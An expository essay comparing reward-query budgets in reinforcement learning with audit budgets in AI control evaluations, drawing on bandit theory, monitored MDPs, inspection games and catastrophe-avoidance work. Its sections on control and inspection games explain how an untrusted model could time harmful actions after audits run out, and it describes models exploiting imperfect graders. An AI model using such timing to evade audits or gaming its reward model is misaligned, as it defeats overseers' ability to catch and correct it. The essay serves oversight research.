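An agent with a capped number of queries has no reason to leave any unused. Merlis, Efroni and Mannor (2021), in *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied how few queries an agent needs if it stops querying once it has learned enough. To tell apart two options whose average rewards differ by D, it needs on the order of ln T / D² queries, where ln is the natural logarithm.

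The logarithm appears because the agent has to be nearly certain before it stops querying. The probability that m answers favor the wrong option shrinks roughly as e^(−mD²). A wrong decision could reduce the agent's reward by D in each remaining round, so the agent must reduce that probability to about 1/T. Setting e^(−mD²) equal to 1/T gives m = ln T / D².

For T = 10,000, ln T is 9.21. Dividing by 0.1² gives about 920 queries, and dividing by 0.05² gives about 3,700. The last column of the table solves the formula for the smallest difference an agent could detect if it queried in 1% of rounds.

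| Rounds, T | Queries if D = 0.1 | Queries if D = 0.05 | Smallest D detectable with queries in 1% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 920 (9.2% of rounds) | 3,700 (37%) | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 1,150 (1.2%) | 4,600 (4.6%) | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,380 (0.14%) | 5,500 (0.55%) | 0.04 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of queries needed, while lengthening the run from 10,000 rounds to a million increases it by only half. A query budget stated as a percentage of rounds therefore means little unless the run's length is also given. For a difference of 0.1, querying in 1% of rounds gives far too few queries in a run of 10,000 rounds, but about seven times as many as needed in a run of a million.

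The figures leave out constant factors, which can be large, so the table is more reliable for proportions than for absolute counts. Merlis and colleagues guarantee that their algorithm needs at most about 24 × ln T / D² queries per option. At D = 0.1 and T = 10,000, that is 22,100 queries, more than the number of rounds. The guarantee has to cover unlucky runs, so typical numbers may be much lower.

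Small differences take the most queries to detect and matter the least. If D is 0.05, an agent that picks the worse option 10,000 times in a row loses 500. Making 3,700 queries to avoid that loss is worthwhile only if each query lowers its score by less than about 0.14. If D is 0.5, the agent can avoid a loss of 5,000 with about 37 queries.

Until an agent has enough answers to its reward queries, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, if two options' average rewards differ by 0.1 and the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, Merlis and colleagues' lower bound implies that an agent with 12 or fewer answers about the worse option will, on average, still pick it in at least a quarter of rounds. This applies to any strategy that does at least as well as random choice on every problem.

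When two options are equally good, an agent may keep querying because it can't rule out a tiny difference between them, even though its choice doesn't affect its reward. Merlis and colleagues proved that the number of queries then has to grow faster than ln T, where T is the number of rounds. In a simulation of 100,000 rounds with one good option and one bad one, their algorithm used about 1/150 as many queries as other methods but had four times their regret. Its overall score was higher than theirs if each query deducted more than 0.25% of the best reward. The savings in queries disappeared when they added a second option as good as the first.

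### Rewards that nobody can see

In the problems so far, the agent could query any reward. Often it can't, for example because the supervisor never works evenings or the sensors don't cover every room. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study this situation in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A monitored one adds a monitor that either shows the agent its true reward or hides it. Hidden rewards still count towards the agent's score.

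The agent may be able to influence the monitor. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent sees the value of coins only after it presses a button, and it receives a penalty while the monitoring is on. An optimistic agent assumes that any coin whose value it hasn't seen is worth as much as possible, so it takes the nearest one, which happens to have a small value. To learn that a more distant coin is worth more, it first has to press the button, which brings no reward in itself.

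Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. Kazemipour and colleagues describe an agent that can go up to some gold, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see, which could be a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. They define the best policy here as the one that would be best if every permanently hidden reward were as low as possible, so the agent takes the gold. If the gold is worth 6 and the left path leads to a treasure worth 10, the agent loses 4 on every visit. More queries can't reduce this loss, because none of them would reveal what is on the left.

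Pessimism can make an agent avoid rewards that are merely difficult to see. To address this, Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm alternates between searching for rewards it hasn't seen yet and assuming the worst about any that remain hidden. They proved a limit on how much experience the algorithm needs to get close to the best cautious policy, the first such result for monitored processes.

An agent can also estimate the hidden rewards. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) replaces the table of estimated rewards used in earlier work with a model that can generalise to new states. A cleaning robot could use its grades from supervised rooms to predict its grade in an unsupervised one. The prediction may be good if the rooms are alike, but badly wrong if the unsupervised room contains a hazard that the others don't.

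### Human answers and hypothetical behaviour

Larger learning systems rely heavily on such predictions. In the 2017 experiments, for example, people judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions. On the simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues also compared 350, 700 and 1,400 answers from the synthetic oracle. With 1,400 answers, the agents did slightly better than agents trained directly on the true reward. The team suggested that learning was easier because the reward model also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to a reward. The score from training on the true reward is therefore a useful comparison for a limited query budget, but it isn't always an upper limit.

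People took three to five seconds to make each comparison, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

The 2017 agents had to act before anyone could judge the action, which is a problem if the action is dangerous. In theory, an agent can ask about an action without taking it. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) analyses a learner that incurs a penalty of c for each option whose outcome it chooses to see, including options it didn't take. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea to neural networks with a method called ReQueST.

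ReQueST first learns to simulate the environment from recordings of random behaviour. It then generates hypothetical behaviour, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It chooses some of this behaviour because several reward models predict different rewards for it, and some because it is unlike anything the user has already labelled. It also shows the user the behaviour that the reward model rates highest, to expose mistakes an agent could exploit, and lowest, to collect examples of unsafe behaviour. The agent starts work only once the user is satisfied with the reward model.

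In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. Methods that learned only from real behaviour had no training data that included the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues report that ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state and that its agent never entered one. However, the agent reached the goal in only roughly 60% to 80% of tests, according to *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019). The users were simulated, and the method depends on a good model of the environment, which is hard to build for complex visual settings.

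### Replacing most of an expert's grades

A query can take much longer to answer when the agent is writing long documents. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied tasks that an expert can judge well but only on a small number of outputs. They used a stronger AI model in place of the human expert, which let them compare a small number of expert grades with a practically unlimited supply.

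The experiments used two settings. In one, the small model Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the first experiment for a proposed research project in AI alignment, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output, then scored the output from 0 to 100.

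The method uses a cheap grader, which is a copy of the model in training, to supply the reward between expert grades:

1. The model trains to increase the cheap grader's score.
2. After a while, the cheap grader's score keeps rising but the expert's score starts to fall, because the model is now exploiting the grader's mistakes. Training should stop before this goes far, since the damage is difficult to reverse.
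3. The expert grades a fresh set of outputs.
4. Ye and Benton use the new critiques and scores to improve the cheap grader, and training continues.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (score with direct expert training − starting score).

The expert assigned all three scores. In direct expert training, the expert graded every output, which took on the order of 100,000 grades. This training raised the expert's rating of the outputs by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. Recovering 35% of the gap therefore adds about 14 points for stories and 6 for research plans.

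| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap grader with no improvements | 8% | 39% |
| Better instructions for the writer, with no training | 0% | 25% |
| Cheap grader with better grading instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Cheap grader fine-tuned on expert grades | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

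Better grading instructions were usually a rubric, a set of criteria that another model wrote after comparing the expert's grades with the cheap grader's. Rubrics helped a lot with stories, but for research plans a grader with a rubric did no better than the unimproved grader. Haiku 4.5 was already much better at judging its task than Qwen3-8B was at judging its own, so it had less to gain from a rubric.

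The rubric experiments used most of their expert grades to test rubrics rather than to write them. Each rubric drew on only ten graded outputs. For stories, Ye and Benton used another 800 grades to compare 20 candidate rubrics and keep the best, and then 100 at a time to check whether the expert's score had started to fall. A query budget has to include queries for testing the reward model as well as for building it.

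Fine-tuning, which changes the grader's internal weights, was more effective but needed many grades at the start. With only a few examples, it made Qwen3-8B a worse judge. The smallest version that worked well for stories used 3,000 grades at the start and 1,500 more at each update, and closed about 80% of the gap. The largest used 20,000 at the start and 10,000 more at each update, and closed it completely.

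The written critiques mattered more than the scores. A grader trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. A grader trained only on scores was much easier to exploit, even with as many examples as the largest version, and the model began exploiting it within 200 training steps of every update.

Even a tenfold saving can leave people with a lot of work. If a person took half an hour to grade a research plan, 100,000 grades would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work, and 10,000 would still take almost three years. Savings with human experts could be larger or smaller, since people's preferences are more complicated than the stand-in's. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks.

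### Does it help to choose what the expert grades?

The theory of active reinforcement learning suggests that an agent should query where an answer would be most useful. Ye and Benton tested this idea when choosing examples for the grading instructions. They compared random selection with picking outputs whose scores varied widely when the cheap grader graded them repeatedly, and with picking outputs on which the cheap grader and the expert disagreed most. Neither alternative made the improved grader agree better with the expert than random selection did. Agreement differed more between two sets of instructions written from the same examples than between the averages for the selection methods.

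The researchers tested selection only narrowly, picking five to ten examples at a time from a pool of about 100. They didn't try it with fine-tuning, which uses thousands of examples. Picking the outputs with the most disagreement saves no queries, because the expert has to grade the whole pool first.

Selection has worked better in research on human preferences, where an oracle picks the better of two responses. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) trained several reward models and had each vote for the best of 20 responses to a prompt. It sent a pair of responses to the oracle if the votes were split, and used the models' own judgement if they mostly agreed. With the same number of oracle queries, it beat three other methods on two small language models, although its lead over the strongest of them was small in one case. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026)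 matched or beat the results from ordinary datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. Two of its selection methods favour pairs in which one response is likely to be much better than the other, rather than pairs that are hard to judge.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the largest reduction in queries. Its system needed fewer than 20,000 preference labels to match a standard method that used 200,000. Query selection accounts for only part of this reduction, because the system also updated its language model and reward model after every batch of 64 prompts, whereas the standard method collected all its labels before training. The paper projects a 1,000-fold reduction with a million labels, but this extrapolates far beyond its data. The labels came from a reward model trained on human choices, so the experiment doesn't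 show how much of the reduction would remain if people answered the queries.

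## What do the two scoring schemes share, and where do they differ?

Control evaluations and research on reward queries both rely on a trusted judgement that is too scarce to use on every case. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a few calls to the true objective with frequent calls to an imperfect proxy, which describes both schemes. In a control evaluation, the trusted judgement is a person's audit and the proxy is the monitor's suspicion score. For a learning agent, the trusted judgement is the oracle's answer and the proxy is whatever predicts that answer between queries, such as a reward model. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which examines approval gates for coding agents, treats oversight as partly an allocation problem, because routine and dangerous cases draw on the same pool of human attention.

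Researchers in both fields then plot performance against the number of judgements. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) gives two points on such a curve, with an AI model as the auditor. When the auditor inspected every action, the system detected 81.5% of 81 unsafe runs. When a lightweight filter first selected which actions to inspect, the number of audits fell by about 71% and the system still detected 72.8%, seven fewer runs. False alarms also halved, from 11.8% to 5.9% of safe runs, so stricter flagging may explain some of the missed runs. For learning, Ye and Benton plotted the performance gap recovered against the number of expert grades.

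You can read a curve like this as the performance reached with a given budget or the budget needed for a given performance. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a guide to training wildlife-monitoring models with few expert labels, defines label efficiency in either way, with the number of labels as the budget. Control evaluations usually fix the budget and report the performance, such as 80% safety at a 1% budget, while learning researchers often fix the performance and report the saving, such as ten times fewer expert grades. The bell-curve monitor that catches 37% of harmful actions at a 1% budget would need a budget of about 12% to catch 80%.

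### What differs between an audit and a query

| | Audit in a control evaluation | Query by a learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what to check? | The evaluators, through a monitor and a threshold | The agent, or a selection rule in its training method |
| Does the answer change the agent? | No, it decides what happens to the audited action | Yes, it changes what the agent does later |
| Is the score an average or a worst case? | The lowest safety among the attacks tried | Usually the average reward over all episodes |
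| What does one unit buy? | A chance to stop one harmful action | Information about every similar action |
| What counts as usefulness? | The share of main tasks completed, reported separately from safety | Whatever the true reward includes, in a single total |
| How do researchers count the budget? | As a share of honest actions | Usually as a number of queries |

The two schemes also differ in when the agent or auditor chooses what to check. The agents that Krueger and colleagues studied could query the reward only for their current action, and had to decide before seeing where that action led. Auditors can review a day's records and pick the most suspicious actions, as long as any harm is still reversible.

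Learning theory also has worst cases, such as the T^(2/3) growth in regret, but they concern the hardest set of options an agent might face. Regret is still summed over every round, so a single bad action barely affects it. If evaluators counted one harmful action in 10,000 as an ordinary failure, the success rate would fall by 0.01 percentage points, but in a control evaluation that action could make the whole run a safety failure.

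The two schemes also treat usefulness differently. If a single score adds 1 point for a completed task and subtracts 30 for an unsafe shortcut, an agent can make up for the shortcut by completing 30 more tasks. Control evaluations report safety and usefulness separately, so completing more tasks can't raise the safety score.

### One stream of actions, scored both ways

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, half with method A and half with method B. Method A succeeds 60% of the time and method B 40%, but nobody knows this yet. One of the actions is harmful. A trusted person reviews 100 actions, 50 chosen at random from each method.

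Used as queries, these looks usually identify the better method. A success with A and a failure with B each count as a vote for A, and each has a 60% chance, so A gets 60 of the 100 votes on average. If a coin toss settles ties, A wins about 98% of the time. An agent that uses the winner for its next 10,000 actions can expect about 5,960 successes, compared with 5,000 if it keeps using both methods equally.

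Krueger and colleagues call this kind of problem best-arm identification. Its score is simple regret, the gap between the best option and the one the agent finally chooses. Here the agent chooses B about 2% of the time and loses 20 percentage points when it does, so its simple regret averages about 0.4 percentage points.

As audits, the same 100 looks catch the harmful action 1% of the time, or 37% if the bell-curve monitor chooses them.

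The scores differ so much because learning can generalise from a sample, while catching the harmful action requires finding that particular action. The 4,950 unchecked uses of method A succeed about as often as the 50 checked ones, so the sample can represent them. No other action can represent the harmful one, so if the 100 checks miss it, they give almost no clue to which of the remaining 9,900 actions it is.

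The length of the stream therefore affects the two scores very differently:

| Actions in the stream | Chance that 100 looks identify the better method | Chance that 100 looks catch one harmful action | Looks needed for a 98% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% | 10% | 980 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1% | 9,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 0.01% | 980,000 |

It therefore makes sense to state a query budget as a number and an audit budget as a percentage. A hundred answers are enough to compare the two methods however long the agent works, but a hundred random audits protect less as the stream grows.

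The reviewer could also use the same audits to estimate what share of the actions are harmful. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) studies how to choose queries to estimate the share of a collection that belongs to a given class. If 100 random audits find no harm, the reviewer can be 95% confident that less than 3% of the actions are harmful. In a stream of 10,000 actions, almost 300 could still be harmful.

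### The best case to check depends on the aim

Careful selection makes audits far more effective, but it may matter less for queries, as in Ye and Benton's tests.

The two aims also favour different choices. Garnett and colleagues use the term active search for finding as many members of a class as possible. They point out that catching a fraudster has monetary value, whereas an accurate model of fraud is useful only if it helps to catch more fraudsters. They show that a searcher who can check only one more item should choose the one most likely to be a target. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) contrasts active search with active learning, which chooses examples to reduce a model's errors. A common rule in active learning is uncertainty sampling, which checks the case whose probability of being a target is closest to 50%. An action that is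 95% likely to be harmful is therefore an excellent one to audit, but uncertainty sampling would choose a borderline case instead.

*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) shows that a rule for choosing training examples can be poor at finding relevant items. It simulated four ways of choosing which CVs a selection committee should label to train a sorting tool. The choice made little difference to how well the tool ranked the CVs. But at budgets of 12 to 120 labels, uncertainty sampling selected only one top-tier CV, and 82% of the CVs it selected were irrelevant. With uncertainty sampling, the committee's total effort came to about 82% of the pool, compared with 69% for random selection and 65% with no labelling. The committee had to read every CV it labelled, so labels that were useful only for training wasted its time.

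Rarity makes learning harder too, because an agent can't learn what harm looks like without an example. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) notes that finding one member of a very rare class can use up the entire labelling budget. Suppose an action is harmful if its value on some scale falls within a band that covers a thousandth of the scale. An agent querying at random would need about 1,000 tries, on average, to hit the band. Once it has a first example, it can find each edge of the band by repeatedly halving the range where the edge could lie. Locating an edge to within a ten-thousandth of the scale takes about 14 queries, so the agent can learn the rule in fewer than 30 more.

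### Is an audit a kind of query?

An audit can be described as a query about a reward that is very negative for harm. Give each completed task a reward of 1 and each harmful action a reward of −H. Krueger and colleagues state that an agent should query a reward if the expected value of the answer is greater than the query cost, c. If people can stop any harmful action they find, an audit is worth p × H, where p is the probability that the action is harmful. They should therefore audit an action if

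p × H > c.

This rule ranks actions in the same order as a well-designed suspicion score. It also lets us infer from an audit budget how many audits the operator treats catching one harmful action as worth. With the bell-curve monitor and one harmful action in 10,000, an action at the 1% threshold has about a 0.14% chance of being harmful. An operator who stops auditing there is acting as if catching one harmful action were worth roughly 700 audits. If only one action in a million were harmful, the same budget would imply roughly 70,000 audits.

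An auditor can also learn from each audit where to look next, much as an agent learns from queries. Garnett and colleagues give an example with three items, two of which always have the same label. In audit terms, suppose there is a 20% chance that the two matching actions are both harmful, and a 25% chance that an unrelated third action is. An auditor who can check two actions and starts with the third, the most suspicious, will find 0.45 harmful actions on average. Starting with one of the matching pair raises the average to 0.6, because if that action is harmful, the auditor knows that the other one is too. Garnett and colleagues also proved that the advantage of planning further ahead can be arbitrarily large.

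One reason to treat an audit as a different quantity from a reward query is that its answer is used differently. In Krueger and colleagues' formula, a query whose answer never reaches the agent only adds c to the agent's regret. Evaluators don't retrain the untrusted model between actions in a control evaluation, so under that formula every audit would only add regret. But an audit combines a query with a veto, and in a standard control evaluation all of its benefit comes from the veto, which lets a person stop the action or undo its effects.

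A very negative reward also removes the efficiency that makes small query budgets attractive. Up to a constant factor, telling two options apart takes σ²/D² answers, where D is the difference between their average rewards and σ is the standard deviation of a single reward. For methods A and B above, σ² is 0.24 and D is 0.2, so the result is 6. Now suppose two methods complete tasks equally well, but one of them also does harm once in 10,000 actions, with H set at 10,000:

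1. The average loss from harm is 10,000 × 1/10,000, so D is 1.
2. The standard deviation is about 10,000 × √(1/10,000), so σ is about 100.
3. The number of answers needed is therefore on the order of 100²/1², or 10,000.

The difference in average reward is five times as large as before, but detecting it takes well over a thousand times as many answers. Ten thousand is also roughly the average number of random audits needed to find one harmful action, so treating an audit as a query doesn't make the action easier to find.

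The reward formula is a good way to decide how much auditing is worth doing, but it doesn't justify applying a result about learning from a few queries to catching rare harm. Comparisons of published scores are more accurate when they treat audits and queries as different quantities.

### Why UK AISI separates the two areas

In UK AISI's research agenda, scalable oversight addresses the risk that developers reward the wrong behaviour, while control addresses the risk that a model deliberately undermines its safeguards. AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* warns that control methods don't reliably scale past a certain level of capability, because the work becomes too difficult for human auditors without further scientific progress. More capable models would need better alignment, and scalable oversight is part of that research. A high control score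 for today's models is therefore weak evidence that developers will be able to train later models well.

For scalable oversight, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* proposes training models during use, with a suitable reward model, so that they stay honest as their work changes. It cautions that this "only works on average" and that individual outputs could still be dishonest. That makes the method inadequate where a single dishonest output could cause serious harm.

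The areas overlap. AISI's *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming* calls for scalable oversight methods that still work when a model tries to subvert them, and for control-style tests of those methods. It also calls for research on how many examples developers need to train away bad behaviour that monitors have detected. That research would help connect the two scores by showing how useful an audit is once developers use its result for training.

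### Converting one score into the other

To turn a safety score into regret, an operator needs two numbers that a control evaluation doesn't provide: how often the model attempts harm and how much a successful attempt costs. If the model makes a attempts, each with the same chance of success, and each success costs H, then

expected loss from harm = a × (1 − safety) × H.

Suppose safety is 80% and a successful attack does as much damage as 1,000 failed tasks. If the model attempts one attack in every run, the expected loss equals 200 failed tasks per run. If it attempts one in only 1 run out of 100, the expected loss equals 2 failed tasks per run. The operator would then add the loss from main tasks the model failed to complete.

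Regret alone does not determine a safety score. A regret of 200 could come from 200 failed tasks and no harm, or from a 20% chance of a harmful action that adds 1,000 to regret. Evaluators would have to record harmful actions separately and test the agent against deliberate attacks before they could say how safe it was.

The budgets must also be in the same units, because a query about a whole episode may take far more work than an audit of one command.

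A learning result could predict how well audits prevent harm only under narrower conditions. Developers would have to use the audit results to change the model's behaviour. Harmful actions would have to recur and be similar enough for a sample to represent them. Each would have to do little damage, because some would happen before the correction. For example, if 5% of actions were harmful in the same way, auditing 100 actions at random would catch at least one harmful action 99.4% of the time, and a single correction might prevent the rest.

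## What changes when the agent anticipates the checks, or one mistake is final?

If a method does harm 5% of the time, 100 random audits will almost certainly expose it. This assumes that the agent would act the same way wherever the audits fell. Correcting the method after an audit exposes it is enough only if the earlier harm can be made up for later. Since the 1960s, game theorists have studied opponents who plan around checks, and learning theorists have more recently studied agents that can make irreversible mistakes.

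### One inspection over two periods

The theory of inspections grew out of arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. Dresher noted that a violator might make detection less likely by tampering with the whole collection from which the inspector samples.

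An inspection game models the contest between an inspector with too few checks and an inspectee who would gain by breaking the rules. In Dresher's version, the inspectee violates at most once and can count the inspector's visits. The inspector catches a violation only by inspecting in the period when it happens. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) solved a more general version that allows several violations of different value.

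The simplest case has two periods and one inspection. The inspectee gets +1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for obeying the rules. Let p be the probability that the inspector uses the inspection in the first period.

1. If the inspectee violates in the first period, its average payoff is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p.
2. If it waits, it sees whether the inspector has used the inspection. If so, it can violate safely and get 1. If not, the inspector is sure to catch a violation in the second period, so it obeys and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth p on average.
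3. The inspector wants to make the better of these two options as unattractive as possible. That happens when they are equal, so 1 − 2p = p and p = 1/3.

The inspector should therefore inspect first with probability 1/3, which makes the game worth 1/3 to the violator. Holding the inspection back more often than not helps because an unused inspection still deters. If the inspector tossed a fair coin instead, the game would be worth 1/2 to the violator, who could wait and find the inspection already used half the time.

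The violator also has to be unpredictable, and violates in the first period with probability 1/3. If both play this way, the violator violates undetected in 4/9 of games, is caught in 1/9, and does not violate in the other 4/9.

### When the inspections run out

By von Stengel's formula, a game with one inspection over n periods and a penalty of B for being caught is worth (n − 1)/(n + B) to the violator. With one inspection in 100 periods (a 1% rate) and a penalty of 1, the game is worth 99/101, or about 0.98, so the inspection hardly deters violations. Even with a penalty of 100, it is worth about 0.50, because the violator can wait until the inspection has been used.

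If the inspector instead checks each period independently with a probability of 1%, the average number of inspections is the same, but they never run out. A violation is then worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, so the inspectee does better to obey. This is a reason to state an audit budget as a share of actions when the AI might keep count of the audits. Von Stengel suggests an overall frequency of inspections as a possible extension of his inspection model.

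If being caught ends the game but carries no further penalty, the inspector does best to choose which periods to inspect completely at random. With a penalty, the inspector should save more of the inspections for later. The best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the inspectee intends or has already got away with, as long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the inspectee would have gained from it. This helps because an inspector usually can't know about the violations it missed.

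### Announcing the odds and keeping to them

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, describe a single encounter between a citizen and an inspector who is free to choose whether to inspect. The citizen gains g from a crime and loses p if caught. The inspector loses k on each inspection and gains r for catching a crime. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the inspector inspects with probability g/p and the citizen commits a crime with probability k/r.

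The penalty, p, has no effect on the crime rate. If g is 1, p is 10, k is 1 and r is 20, the inspector inspects 10% of the time and the citizen offends 5% of the time. Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate to 5%, but the citizen still offends 5% of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same paradox in a game between an AI system that solves problems and another that audits its answers.

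The result depends on players reasoning their way to the equilibrium. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations of finite populations that learn by imitation, high penalties did suppress crime. The result also depends on the inspector being free to inspect less. If an operator commits to auditing a fixed 1% of actions, a penalty more than 100 times the gain makes a violation unprofitable.

Game theorists call such a commitment leadership. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) explain in *Inspection games* that the inspector becomes the leader by announcing a strategy and being bound by it. In the two-period game above, the inspector gains nothing by announcing the odds, because the inspector's loss is exactly the violator's gain. Announcing them can help when the inspector would rather see no violation than catch one, as most inspectors would.

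Suppose the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one. Without commitment, the inspectee violates in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's average loss is 2/3. If the inspector commits to inspecting in the first period with probability 1/3, the inspectee violates only in the second period, and only if the inspector has already used the inspection, which happens a third of the time. The inspector's average loss halves to 1/3, while the inspectee's payoff doesn't change.

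Commitment helps because an inspector who expected good behaviour would prefer to save the inspection, and the inspectee knows it. Without commitment, the inspectee therefore has to violate often enough to make inspecting worthwhile. If the odds of inspection are exactly 1/3, the inspectee is indifferent between violating and waiting, but the inspector can make waiting the better choice by raising the odds very slightly.

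The inspector should announce the probability of an audit but keep the randomly drawn schedule secret. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) treats these as separate choices and notes that a random schedule provides no surprise if the auditee can read it in advance.

It is harder to say what would deter an AI model. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) describes security strategies that must be random and announced, but warns that they are hard to apply because defenders know little about how adversaries value the outcomes. Developers know even less about what an untrusted model would count as a penalty. Control evaluations order the model to attack, so they don't measure deterrence. If announcing the audits deterred nine out of ten attempts, expected harm would fall by 90% but the safety score would stay the same.

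### Queries against an adversary

A learning agent can also face an opponent that exploits its pattern of checks. Efroni and colleagues studied a greedy agent that queries whenever its budget allows. It does well as long as situations arise at random and the budget doesn't react to the agent. When it can't query, it picks at random from the policies it used in earlier rounds where it did.

They also constructed a case in which the greedy agent fails. In each round, the agent faces one of two situations, each with two options, and a coin toss decides whether it receives another query. An adversary presents situation 1 whenever a query arrives and situation 2 whenever none does. The agent uses each query as soon as it arrives, so it learns only about situation 1.

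Over 10,000 rounds, the agent meets situation 2 about 5,000 times and picks the wrong option in about half of those rounds. If each wrong choice loses 1 unit of reward, its total regret is about 2,500. Regret grows in proportion to the length of the run, even though the agent is allowed to query in half of all rounds.

Confidence-budget matching avoids this because it stops querying options whose rewards the agent can already estimate well, which leaves queries for situation 2. Its regret in this example grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors. Auditors could make the greedy agent's mistake by using up each day's audits on the first suspicious actions they saw, leaving none for the evening.

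Efroni and colleagues' adversary is weaker than the one in a control evaluation, where the adversary is the agent taking the actions. Their adversary chooses the situations or the budget, but the average rewards stay fixed and the agent is trying to do well.

### When losses average out

Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2017 experiments with human preferences, defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. By this definition, a situation is not low-stakes if the system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources before anyone responded.

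Low stakes make learning from a sample much safer. The system may handle new kinds of cases badly for a while, but its developers can train it on those cases before the losses add up. Christiano proposed low stakes as a simpler problem to solve first, and did not claim that all real decisions are low-stakes. Low-stakes decisions can still lead to disaster if things get worse in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

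Formally, the aim is for the system's total value to fall short of a well-behaved system's by no more than about ρ × k × √T. Here ρ is the largest difference any one decision can make to the total value, k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up, and T is the number of decisions overall. If T is a million, k is 10 and ρ is 1, the allowed loss is about 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. If one decision could destroy a million units of value, the allowed loss would be about 10 billion, which is too large to guarantee anything.

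Averages are a poor guide when a single failure is final. Suppose each action has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of getting through 10,000 actions without one is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

The average risk per action is still only 0.01%, but the agent will probably not reach the end. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn without anyone resetting them, multiplies the chances of surviving each step in the same way, but lets the risk vary between steps.

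Audits lower the risk per action if people can stop whatever they catch. A catch rate of c turns a risk of 1 in 10,000 into (1 − c) in 10,000:

| Catch rate | Chance of no catastrophe in 10,000 actions | Chance of no catastrophe in 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 37% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

The second row corresponds to the bell-curve monitor with a 1% audit budget. If the agent runs ten times as long, the risk per action must be ten times lower to keep the same odds.

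Ordinary regret doesn't capture this problem. If an agent's regret grows only as √T, its error rate keeps falling, and learning theorists would count that as success, even though the agent would never get past its first mistake if each mistake were final.

### Asking for help before acting

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced the sum of rewards with a product. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff at step t, written μₜ, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and

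regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs).

If the mentor would finish safely 99% of the time and the agent 60% of the time, regret is 0.39. The aim is for both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as runs get longer. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but low regret isn't very reassuring if the mentor is careless.

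The agent never sees its payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was, so it has to rely on similarity between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor's action was right in one situation, copying it in another adds a risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two. They call this local generalization. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot.

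Similarity alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of steps with a request for help falls to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Divide a line of possible situations into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk. A coin toss decides which is which, so advice about one section reveals nothing about the others.
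2. Make the risk zero at the edges of each section and highest in the middle. Narrow sections can then contain only small risks, as local generalization requires.
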